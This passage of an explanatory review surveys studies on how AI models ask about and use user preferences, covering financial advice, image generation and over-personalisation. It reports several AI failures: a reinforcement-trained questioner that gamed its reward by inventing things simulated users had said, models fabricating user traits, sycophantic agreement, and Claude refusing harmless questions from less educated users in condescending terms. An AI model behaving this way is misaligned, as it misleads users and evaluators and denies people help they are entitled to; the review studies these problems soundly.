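### Training on profiles with the answers removed

If a plain instruction isn't enough, a developer can train a model to ask better questions. Montazeralghaem and colleagues made training examples from profiles of people's taste in films, which a language model had written from each person's ratings. Gemini 2.0 sorted the facts in each profile from general to specific, then wrote a question that would reveal each one.

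The researchers deleted the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific. At each step they saved the incomplete profile with the question that would restore the missing fact. For example, if a profile still listed someone's favourite genres but no longer their favourite directors, the question would be about directors. In reverse order, these steps form a conversation that starts with an empty profile and moves from general questions, such as those about genres, to more specific ones.

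The researchers trained Gemma, a model with 7 billion parameters, on these examples and then let it ask a simulated user up to ten questions. They compared the profile it assembled with the user's real profile using ROUGE and BLEU, which measure overlap in wording on a scale from 0 to 1. Training raised the ROUGE score from 0.40 to 0.68 and the BLEU score from 0.28 to 0.49.

That is a large gain in recovering facts, but the study didn't test whether those facts led to better film recommendations. The measures count every recovered fact, whether or not it would change a recommendation. The training taught Gemma to recover more facts, but not to judge which were worth knowing in the sense of the earlier calculation.

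### Predicting the answers to unasked questions

Preferences tend to be correlated, so a user's answer about one can help predict others. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) used such patterns to learn more from each question.

The method first learns from many complete profiles how preferences are related. For a new user, it starts from what people typically want and chooses a question whose answer should be especially informative. After each answer, it updates its predictions for every preference, including those it hasn't asked about, and chooses the next question. After five questions, it passes the predicted profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the response.

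In one example, two users both get a question about conversational tone. One strongly wants it, so the next question is about humour. The other strongly dislikes it, so the method predicts that they prefer formality, and the next question is about formal definitions. The method eventually identifies all three of each user's preferences.

Bose and colleagues tested the method on four of the tasks from *PrefDisco*, again with simulated users. The table gives the scores, normalised so that 100 is the result with the full profile. Llama 3.1 8B asked the questions in the rows for the plain instruction and for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it, here for conversations that ended in a well-matched answer.

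| How the assistant got its profile | Medicine | Mathematics | Social situations | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction to ask | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Average profile, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Bayesian questioning | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

The Bayesian method did best on every task, although it has only about 12,000 parameters and Llama has 8 billion. But asking questions accounted for less than half of its advantage over the plain instruction. An assistant that asked nothing and assumed everyone had average preferences scored between 72 and 82, and the five questions added 4 to 6 points.

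Bose and colleagues argue that an answer aimed at the average fails users who differ from it, and the average score could well hide some users whom such an answer suits badly. The result is still a strong reason to improve the default answer before adding questions. In the saver's example, too, a better compromise made the question less valuable.

Using the patterns between preferences mattered more than choosing the questions well. Five well-chosen questions closed 24% of the gap between the average profile and the full one, while five random questions closed 21%. Without using those patterns, asking even many questions barely improved on the average profile.

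On the mathematics task, the model trained with reinforcement learning asked every user the same questions, whatever they replied. When the simulated users gave fuller replies, the model learned to cheat by inventing things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulated users accepted them. A real person would presumably object, but the researchers' automatic score would not have revealed the fabrication.

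### Letting the model calculate

Dong and colleagues had language models apply the value-of-a-question formula during the conversation, with no extra training. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it predicts the possible replies, revises the probabilities for each reply and estimates how good its best answer would then be. It subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value, asks the question with the highest result, and stops when no result is positive.

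The method asks more questions when a correct answer is worth more. In a guessing game, identifying an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing a patient was worth 10, while the penalty for each question was the same. In the diagnosis task, the model kept asking questions for several rounds longer than a simpler method that stops at a set level of confidence.

The method worked less well when the penalty for asking questions was high. At a penalty of 0.05 per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives to the task. At a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, while a model that asked nothing would have scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the method shouldn't on average do worse than asking nothing, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. Gemini probably overestimated how much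 its questions would help. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less accurate for medical diagnosis than for animals.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a similar calculation but also compare asking with giving an answer that the user can correct. In planning household tasks for simulated users with particular preferences, their method satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically to ask about such tasks, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. In a question-answering task where users could easily correct the assistant, asking first often had no advantage by the method's calculation.

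### Learning to ask within a few turns

Calculating the value of every possible question takes many extra steps for each reply. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to recognise valuable questions directly. Their task was image generation, so the missing information was about the picture the user wanted, not about the user. If a user asks for a picture of a family at breakfast, the kind of wood in the table hardly matters unless the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

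The researchers started with detailed descriptions of photographs and split each description into separate details. They hid 1 to 15 of them and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The model, Qwen3-8B, could then question a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only what the model asked. The model made 32 attempts at each request, and training reinforced the attempts that recovered more of the hidden details than the average of the 32.

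Training raised the share of hidden details the model recovered from 27.7% to 78.2% when it could ask one question per detail. When it could ask no questions, the trained version recovered 13.6% and the untrained version 14.8%, so training had improved the model's questions rather than its ability to guess.

The training did not cover when to stop asking questions, and it was less successful at teaching the model this. When the trained model could choose how many questions to ask, it usually asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details. The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who might lose patience at any time, expecting it to learn to ask the most important questions first. It did no better with impatient users than the version trained with patient ones.

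Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the model with 76 people. Each participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for a matching picture and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. Participants used the trained model for half the rounds and the untrained one for the rest.

| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
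| Improvement in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained model's questions improved the picture nearly twice as much, although both improvements are small on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Its questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. Counting questions therefore exaggerates how much effort people saved, although people did finish sooner.

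These participants had an unusual advantage, because the photograph stayed in front of them. If the model asked what colour the car was, they could look. Savers can't look up their own risk tolerance in the same way, and a better question won't make them any surer of it. (How people fared when a model interviewed them about themselves before advising them is the subject of the next section.)

### How many questions people will answer

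In the image study, people stopped after a median of three answers, although the model would have asked up to 15 questions. In at least a quarter of the rounds, they answered one question or none. They knew they could earn a bonus for good results, so ordinary users might stop sooner.

People answered fewer questions with the trained model, which got better results, so some probably stopped early because they felt they had said enough, not because they disliked questions. Others may have been bored. The study didn't collect their reasons, but three questions is a sensible limit for a designer to start with, and the most valuable question should come first.

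People presumably differ in how much questioning they will tolerate. Rahman, Sun and colleagues (2025) built such differences into 50 simulated users for *LikeBench*, a test of how likeable models are in long conversations. Some of the available types dislike follow-up questions, and others enjoy two or three in quick succession. One type wants all the questions together in a numbered list, and another prefers the model to state its assumptions and carry on.

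These types are assumptions about users. A language model suggested the options, and the researchers selected from them without surveying anyone. *LikeBench* also can't show what happens when a model asks too many questions, because none of its seven scores measures whether the number suited the user. The evidence that some real users dislike being questioned is therefore weaker than the confident descriptions of these types might suggest.

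Still, users who do dislike questions can say so in a standing profile, just as others ask for more. This raises the burden of asking, *c* in the value calculation, so the model should ask only when a wrong guess would do real harm. For smaller matters, it can answer at once and state what it has assumed, such as "This assumes you won't need the money for ten years". Users need to reply only if they disagree, and they can correct the assumption in a few words if they notice it.

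## What happened when people were interviewed and then advised

An interview improves advice only if the advice accurately reflects what the user said. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) studied the whole process, from a model's first question to how people ranked stocks after talking to it.

### From first question to ranking

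The researchers recruited 64 people, of whom 60 gave usable data. A poster by Takayanagi and Izumi describes the participants as students from the UK and Japan. They played investors from three written profiles rather than seeking advice for themselves. One investor, Jason Matthews, is a cautious planner who prefers steady returns and resilient companies that pay regular dividends.

The adviser was Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. It first interviewed the participant about the investor's preferences, such as favourite industries and whether the investor wanted volatile or steady stocks. A written summary then went into the prompt for the next stage, in which the participant discussed four stocks with the adviser and ranked them. The researchers compared this ranking with an expert's for the same investor.

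For 29 participants, the study compared an adviser that had the summary with one that had no information about the investor. For the other 31, it compared an extroverted adviser with a conscientious one, both of which had a summary.

The researchers used written profiles, so they knew the right answers. If a real saver says "I like steady companies", nobody can look up whether that is true.

### Where the interviews went wrong

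The model's interviews had an average accuracy of 0.70, where 1 means capturing every preference in the profile. A human expert scored 0.85. For the risk-taking investor, the model scored 0.53 and the expert 0.89.

If the three profiles count equally, the risk-taking investor accounts for most of the difference between the model and the expert. An average gap of 0.15 adds up to 0.45 over three profiles, and 0.36 of that comes from this investor. The model was therefore nearly as good as the expert on the other two.

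Takayanagi and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. Some participants confused investment terms, so they gave the adviser a wrong or contradictory account of the investor. In other cases, the model invented preferences the participant had never expressed. Both errors can be hard to spot in a summary, because a made-up preference reads like a real one.

Showing users the summary before advising them would be an easy safeguard. It should catch many invented details, but a user who thinks "growth stocks" are the ones that pay dividends will approve a summary containing the same mistake.

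The model could explain terms that people confuse before asking about them. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tried this with people shopping for a sweater, who answered questions about ten features such as neckline and material. Depending on their first answer, people without a settled preference saw either example items or a short explanation of the feature. They could then state a preference or say that they didn't care. An adviser could do the same with two example portfolios, one of which did much worse in 2008.

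Larger models still invent details when they write the profile. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B extracted facts about users from their past conversations. Human annotators found fault with an additional 22% of these facts when the conversations were real instead of synthetic. Over half of the doubtful facts were overgeneralisations, such as concluding that someone "is learning French" after one translation request. In other cases, the model mistook details of a task for facts about the user. For example, it recorded that a user had five years of marketing experience because of a made-up cover letter.

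As a second check, Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to flag poorly supported facts and sent those back for revision. This raised the share of facts that people accepted from 58% to above 90% in a trial with 250 facts. The facts came from ordinary conversations. A direct interview should leave less to guess, but the same check would work on its transcript.

### From a wrong profile to a wrong choice

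To measure how well participants chose, Takayanagi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each participant's order and the expert's. The usual formula, Spearman's, uses the difference *d* between the two ranks of each stock:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

With four stocks, *n*(*n*² − 1) is 60, so the formula becomes 1 − (sum of *d*²) / 10. If the expert's order is A, B, C, D and the participant's is B, C, A, D, their ranks for the four stocks differ by 2, 1, 1 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 0.4. Identical orders give a correlation of 1, opposite orders give −1, and random guesses average 0.

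When the adviser had no profile of the investor, the average correlation was 0.11. With 29 people, guessing alone would often produce an average that far from zero, so the advice may not have helped at all. The correlation was 0.48 after a successful interview, meaning one that captured more than half of the preferences, and −0.23 after a failed one.

On these averages, interviewing users is better than skipping the interviews only if at least about half of the interviews succeed. If a share *p* succeed, the expected correlation is 0.48*p* − 0.23(1 − *p*), which exceeds 0.11 when *p* is above 0.48.

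That threshold is rough because the averages come from few people. Results after failed interviews differed detectably from results after successful ones, but not from results without a profile. A failed interview therefore clearly removed the benefit of personalisation, but there is only weak evidence that it made choices worse than having no profile.

Part of the difference may have another explanation. Participants who confused investment terms in the interview probably also understood less of the discussion of the stocks, and might have ranked them badly with any adviser. Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly giving some advisers a correct summary and others a faulty one.

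A trial at a leading Chinese robo-adviser, a service that recommends investments based on a questionnaire, did introduce an error at random. *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* (2026) reports that reversing the order of the answer options for some clients changed their risk assessments, although the order is unrelated to their attitudes to risk. According to the slides on the trial, it also lowered the share of clients who invested by 2.5 percentage points, in a sample of 6,440. The trial didn't involve a language model, but it is better evidence than the student experiment that an error made while asking about preferences can affect real investments.

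### Liking the worse adviser

Participants in Takayanagi and colleagues' study could barely tell the personalised adviser from the one without a profile. They were also more willing to use the extroverted adviser than the conscientious one, although it led them to worse rankings, so user ratings would have been a poor way to choose between those two.

The assigned profiles may explain part of this. A real cautious planner might object at once when the adviser praises a volatile stock, but a student playing one won't feel uneasy, because the student has no money at stake and doesn't dislike volatility. The small model is another limitation, since a stronger one would probably make fewer mistakes in the interview and use the summary more visibly.

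Newer studies address some of these limits, but none repeats the whole experiment of interviewing people about their own preferences and then checking whether their decisions suit them.

### People with questions of their own

People seem to notice tailoring when the subject is their own life. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked 130 Americans to discuss a health question of their own with two chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version that Google had trained to ask for missing details. Participants found the second more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but they had no clear preference about which to use for a future question.

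The layout may have contributed, because the version that asked questions put them in a separate column from its answers. In an earlier round with 11 people, the questions were scattered through long answers, and almost nobody replied to them. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". Sayres and colleagues measured only what people thought of the conversations, not whether the health information was right for them.

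Interviewing people about their preferences can produce an accurate profile, at least of their taste in images. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026), an AI system interviewed people about what they found beautiful and then predicted their judgements better than other humans could. This is an easier test than investing, because people can say immediately whether they like a picture.

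### Feeling understood and missing the mistake

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) tested whether people notice errors after a model has asked about their preferences. The study gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a smart lock, each with three fixed requirements. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, for example whether they would rather install the lock themselves. The assistant's answers followed these preferences, but two out of three broke one of the requirements. In one case, the assistant recommended a lock that people could install themselves but that would take two weeks to arrive, although the task required installation within one week.

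Participants could accept an answer unchanged or ask for corrections:

| Share of answers accepted unchanged | Without questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 61% | 76% |
| Answers with an error | 39% | 52% |
| Error in a part the assistant had asked about | – | 60% |
| Error in another part | – | 43% |

The questions raised acceptance by 15 points for correct answers and 13 points for faulty ones, so they made people more willing to accept an answer but no better at judging it. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because without the questions the assistant had picked the preferences at random, which gave people more to correct.

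That doesn't explain the last two rows, where everyone had answered questions. People accepted errors more often in parts of the task the assistant had asked about. In other parts, they accepted errors about as often as people who had answered no questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that once the assistant had asked about something and followed the reply, people considered the matter settled. But the paragraphs on those parts also matched what people had just said they wanted, and the study can't separate the effect of that match from the effect of being asked.

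After answering the questions, participants felt better understood and more satisfied, and they spent an average of 55 seconds reading each answer instead of 81. Their general trust in the assistant did not change detectably, so researchers measuring only trust would have missed the effect.

The answers were written in advance, and the lock did not bind any participant. People may check more carefully when their own savings are at stake. Unlike Takayanagi and colleagues' participants, these participants stated their own preferences and noticed the personalisation, but they still missed many of the errors.

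### A tailored case for an arbitrary ranking

The closest recent study to Takayanagi and colleagues' is also about stocks. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 American investors rank three anonymised drug companies, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The profiles described the investors themselves but came from a questionnaire instead of an interview.

The researchers assigned GPT-5.4 one of the six possible rankings in rotation, regardless of the investor's preferences, and told it to argue for that ranking as its own. For half the investors, the model tied its argument to their age, work, income, household and values. The recommendation and the evidence about the companies stayed the same, so tailoring could make the argument more persuasive but not the ranking more suitable.

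Tailoring the argument raised the share of investors who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and the changes brought their rankings closer to GPT-5.4's. Investors noticed the tailoring, rating the tailored version 5.57 out of 7 and the untailored version 3.39, and they reported being more influenced by the tailored one. But none of their seven ratings of the AI, which covered qualities such as correctness, intelligence and trustworthiness, changed detectably.

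All three stocks were defensible choices, so Rahman, Cowan and Desai can't say anyone chose badly. The danger is greater when the profile is wrong. If an interview records a cautious person as bold, the adviser may recommend unsuitable stocks and connect them to that person's job and family, which makes the advice more convincing but no better.

The study also compared plain language with a style matched to the investor's personality. Matching the style had no reliable effect on decisions or ratings. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier preference for an extroverted adviser, because Takayanagi and colleagues compared two fixed personalities rather than matching the adviser to each investor. People may like a lively adviser whether or not they are lively themselves.

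### What ratings leave out

Users' ratings of an adviser depend on much besides the quality of the personalisation. In Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues' *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had a summary of a long intake survey in its prompt, another's had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third's had neither. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the AI seemed more than personalisation did. A developer who adds an interview and sees ratings change over the following week therefore needs a comparison group without the interview.

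High ratings don't show that advice affected a decision, either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They rated advice from ChatGPT-5.5 as much more convincing than advice from another participant. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without any advice, differences small enough to be due to chance.

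## When a stated trait is misapplied or ignored

A faulty interview gives the model a wrong profile, but even a correct profile can lead to a bad answer, because the model has to judge which parts matter for each question. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) illustrates this with food. A taste for Sichuan cooking is irrelevant to a question about the weather, though it might help when the user orders dinner. If the user is vegetarian, that should determine what the model suggests.

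### Correct answers that become wrong

A preference about style shouldn't change the facts. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, tested this with multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, common sense and popular misconceptions. The models answered each question with and without a relevant preference, such as a liking for concise explanations. The breakage rate measures how often the preference spoiled a correct answer:

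breakage rate = correct answers that became wrong / answers correct without the preference

The rate was 5.0% for GPT-4.1, 11.5% for GPT-4o mini and 26% for Mistral 7B. For the same questions, the researchers also measured alignment failure, or how often the model didn't follow the preference. Most models failed 10% of the time or less. Janus, a version of Mistral 7B that its developers had trained specifically on people's preferences, had the highest rate, at 16%.

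With a breakage rate of 5%, accuracy can fall by less than 5%, because preferences can also correct wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right without a preference. With one, it gets 4 of those 80 wrong but 3 new ones right, so its total falls only to 79. Okite and colleagues also report how much the set of correct answers changed, which is the share of questions answered correctly at least once that were not answered correctly both times. In this example, that is 7 of 83, or 8.4%. GPT-4.1's figure was also above 8%, so the preferences must have corrected some of its wrong answers.

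Some breakages may be formatting errors. The test checked for the letter of the chosen option, which models left out more often when given a preference. But preferences also interfered with reasoning. A request for brevity could make a model skip steps that a hard question needed, which may also help explain why models lost accuracy in *PrefDisco*.

Asking the models to reason step by step or criticise their own answers didn't reliably help. Results were better when one model answered without seeing the preference and a second model edited the answer to fit it. For Llama 3 70B, this reduced breakage from 5.6% to 1.1%. However, the share of answers that were either wrong or didn't follow the preference fell only from 9.0% to 6.5%. By subtraction, the share that stayed correct but missed the preference rose from 3.4% to 5.4%.

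Editing a drafted answer to fit a user's traits works for preferences about presentation. But if a saver needs the money next year, the reasoning has to account for that from the start, because an editor who learned of it afterwards would have to redo the advice.

### Lower accuracy for less educated users

A user's stated background can also affect a model's accuracy. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Models tended to be less accurate when the biography described a less educated user or a non-native English speaker, and accuracy fell most when it described someone who was both.

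Some of the biographies were caricatures. "Alexei", from a Russian village, wrote in broken English about fishing and old cars, so the models could have been reacting to his writing style rather than his education. In a separate comparison, the researchers kept the wording and hobbies nearly identical and changed only the education and country. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

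| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

GPT-4's accuracy barely changed when the prompt included a user biography. Claude's fell sharply only for the less educated Iranian user, while Llama's fell with every biography, including the educated American's. Adding any biography to the prompt seems to have been the main problem for Llama.

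Claude also refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it had no biography. It wouldn't tell Alexei which type of bomb releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat, although it answered "nuclear" without a biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read Claude's refusals to less educated users and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of them.

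Nobody seems to have repeated this test on current models. The nearest newer evidence is *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), which found that 34 open-weight models gave worse answers to writing requests when the requests were in less fluent English. Those models were responding to how people wrote rather than what they said about themselves. *Same Question, Different Answers* did look at self-descriptions, however, and found that self-described experts got fewer facts. A stated background can change how much correct information someone gets, but the 2024 results don't show which users get less of it today.

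### Personal details that don't belong

An accurate answer can still include irrelevant personal details, such as the user's divorce in reply to a question about fractions. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models for this and two other side effects, using their PRISK framework. Their user profiles listed ten attributes, including age, job, health, mood and preferences. Each model answered the same questions with no information about the user, with the profile, with excerpts from the user's earlier conversations, and with both.

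The table gives the average scores across the 13 models. All three scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| | No information | Profile | Earlier conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free of irrelevant personal details | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Useful options included | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

The profile did more harm than the earlier conversations on all three measures. Models differed most in how many irrelevant details they mentioned. With a profile, GPT-5.4 mini scored 97 on this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 27 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11.

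A model without a profile will almost automatically get a perfect score, since it can't mention details it doesn't have. The researchers also attached the profile to the question, which may have encouraged models to use it by making it look like part of the request. Human ratings of the answers' usefulness didn't closely match the scores either. Some people may not mind a needless reference to their job but object to one about their mental health.

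Memory systems can cause the same problem. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a memory system lowered models' scores for avoiding over-personalisation by 26% to 61%. The systems retrieved old conversations even when they were irrelevant to the question. Attention is the weight a model gives to each part of its prompt. After adjusting for length, the researchers found that the models gave the retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the question.

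Hu and colleagues also count repetition as over-personalisation. A user who once mentioned hiking may welcome one suggestion about it, but will soon tire of a model that brings up hiking in every answer about holidays, gifts and exercise.

### Useful options left out

A profile can also shorten the list of options a user hears about. Wang and colleagues combined 50 profiles with 100 open-ended requests for advice. For each request, they pooled the suggestions from all the models, about 20 in total, and had a language model mark the ones that would be useful to each user. The score is the share of these that the answer included:

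useful options included = useful options recommended / all options useful to that user

The average share of useful options mentioned fell from 81% without a user profile to 43% with one. The options left out depended partly on the user's gender, age and physical health, and Wang and colleagues found that the omissions reinforced social stereotypes.

Personalisation is partly meant to leave things out, and the score doesn't show whether the four remaining options were the best. Human checkers also disagreed with about 16% of the judgments they reviewed about which options were useful. But users can't easily notice a missing option. A saver described as "cautious" in their profile may hear only about savings accounts and never learn that inflation-linked bonds exist.

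### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. If a profile contains a user's opinions, the model can infer what that user would like to hear. When Wang and colleagues changed the user's stated preference in a profile from A to B, 94.8% of the answers switched sides too.

Some of those switches may have been appropriate, since people who want different things from a career should get different advice. PRISK's sycophancy score measures how far an answer moves towards the user's preferences compared with a general answer, so it can penalise good advice as well as flattery.

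*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by counting only inappropriate agreement, where the model endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages in which a user makes a claim, and labelled each claim by how well founded it was. Putting the user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. This increase is far smaller than the 56-point drop in PRISK's average score, and it is a better measure of the harm.

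Inappropriate agreement can increase even when the prompt doesn't include the user's own views. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that it also rose when the prompt contained a conversation with a different person, and fell slightly when the prompt contained long analytical text. Models may become more agreeable whenever the prompt has a personal, social tone.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that mirroring of users' perspectives increased only when models could correctly infer the users' politics. Demographic facts made no significant difference. Leaving political opinions out of a profile should therefore prevent some of the mirroring, unless the model can infer them from other information.

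Leaving out the user's profile won't prevent all sycophancy. Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases in which other readers had said yes. The model sided with the poster 67.5% of the time without a profile, and more often with one.

### Facts the user never gave

Models also add to a profile by guessing. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about an invented user, typically a job and one or two hobbies. The models then completed six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile and describing the user's home. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the 12, sorted the 143,616 resulting claims about users into four groups: restated facts, reasonable inferences, stereotypes and fabrications. The over-inference rate is the share in the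 last two groups:

over-inference rate = (stereotypes + fabrications) / all claims about the user

The rate ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B and averaged 42%. Fabrications were about three times as common as stereotypes. One model described a software engineer's apartment as "modern, functional", though none of the three facts was about the user's home.

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because some tasks, such as describing an unknown home, required the model to make things up. The over-inference rate was 58% for that task and 27% for the birthday gift, which a model could base on a stated hobby. The judge also counted unsupported claims that happened to be true of the user.

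The models were more careful when Sun and colleagues simply asked them what could be inferred from the three facts. The judge found fault with less than 5% of those inferences. A model that has to write about a user could therefore first list what it knows, then mark the rest as guesses.

Guesses do more harm if a product saves them, because the model may use them as facts in later conversations. In a small trial with two invented users, GPT-5.5's stored inferences grew from about 19 to 125 over eight rounds of conversation, though some growth was inevitable because the prompt told the models to keep earlier entries. One inference, an "urban professional lifestyle", stayed in memory even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. Sun and colleagues recommend labelling every stored fact as stated or inferred, but they haven't tested whether this helps.

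Asking a model to check its own claims is only a partial safeguard. Most models identified fairly well which of their answers contained more unsupported claims, but their thresholds for flagging a claim differed. Qwen3-8B flagged 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge flagged 49%. A developer who chose the model with the fewest self-flagged claims could therefore choose the one with the most unsupported claims.

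### Preferences that models know but don't use

If someone says "I don't like jazz" and later asks what to do in New Orleans, a generic answer will probably recommend jazz clubs. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, a benchmark built from 1,000 such pairs of preferences and questions. When ten turns of unrelated conversation separated the preference from the question, most of the models tested respected the preference less than 10% of the time.

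The models may still have had the information when they failed to use it. For restaurant questions, Zhao and colleagues added a sentence reminding the model to consider the user's preferences. After 300 turns, this raised o1-preview's accuracy from 14% to 98%, so it could still find the preference but rarely used it without the reminder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 2% with the same reminder, although the reminder had helped after ten turns. Claude may have lost track of the preference over the longer conversation.

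These models are now old, but newer ones still have both problems. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) separated the two by testing each preference twice, once by asking the model to recall it and once by presenting a situation where it should matter. A model might recall a user's peanut allergy and still recommend pad thai with crushed peanuts. Even the best of the 16 systems acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it could recall. The systems did worst on preferences about health and therapy, where mistakes can be the most dangerous.

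The form in which a model receives a preference also affects whether the model acts on it. With the full conversation history, GPT-4o mini acted on 16.3% of the preferences it recalled, compared with 54.6% when a memory system called Mem0 had extracted the facts. This is a good reason to put an allergy in a standing profile instead of relying on the model to find it in an old chat.

*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and six other models and found that their answers fitted users' preferences less well as the conversation history grew from about 2,000 to 142,000 tokens (word fragments). At the same total length, the fit was worse when more unrelated conversation came after the preference. The users in this test only implied their preferences, and the decline would probably have been smaller if they had stated them directly.

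Models can fail to follow even explicit constraints on how to answer. In *SEQUOR* (2026), most models followed fewer than 60% of users' constraints by the 50th turn, although every constraint still in force had appeared within the previous 15 turns. If an answer must take something important into account, users should therefore repeat it in the question.

### Checking relevance first

To reduce over-personalisation, Wang and colleagues had five of their models reason about whether they needed the profile and earlier conversations before answering. The table shows the average scores for these five:

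| | No information about the user | Profile and conversations | With the relevance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free of irrelevant personal details | 100 | 53 | 91 |
| Useful options included | 81 | 35 | 43 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | 81 | 12 | 40 |

The check removed most of the irrelevant details. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved the most, from 16 to 91. But the check restored few of the missing options and less than half of the lost resistance to sycophancy. Wang and colleagues suggest that a profile changes more about an answer than which details it mentions.

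Another, simpler reason may be that a relevance check works when the right response is to ignore the profile. If someone asks for career advice, their preferences are relevant, so the model rightly keeps them, but the check doesn't determine how much they should influence the answer.

A stricter check could also make models ignore facts they need, which PRISK doesn't measure directly. *PersistBench* (2026) has 400 cases in which stored facts could do harm and 100 in which the model should use them. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it to test a simple change, grouping the stored facts by area of life, such as health or work, instead of giving the model one long list. Across seven models, their best version reduced the misuse of facts from unrelated areas by an average of 8.8% without making the answers less useful.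 Hu and colleagues tested filters that removed or compressed memories before the model saw them, but these helped only a little and often made personalisation worse.

The reminder that worked in PrefEval makes models use preferences more. Adding it to every prompt might fix the New Orleans answer but also lead the model to apply the user's dislike of jazz to tax advice. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests for over-personalisation and includes tasks where the model needs to know the user. Its best result was 53.7%, from Claude Opus 4.8.

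## What people leave out of their self-description

A true self-description can still lead a model to give bad advice if it leaves out the fact that matters most. Kempermann and colleagues illustrate this with the question "How can I get in shape for a big event?" The model gives ordinary advice, such as eating slightly smaller portions, staying above 1,200 calories a day and exercising several times a week. This is harmless for a healthy 27-year-old runner with a supportive family. But the same question could come from a 17-year-old with few friends who has just finished treatment for anorexia, and cutting calories could start a relapse. Both could truthfully add that the event is a wedding in three months, but that detail wouldn't distinguish one from the other.

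### One answer, two safety scores

To measure this problem, Kempermann and colleagues used Reddit posts to write 48 general questions on eight themes, including debt, buying a home, diet and stress. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without any information about the user.

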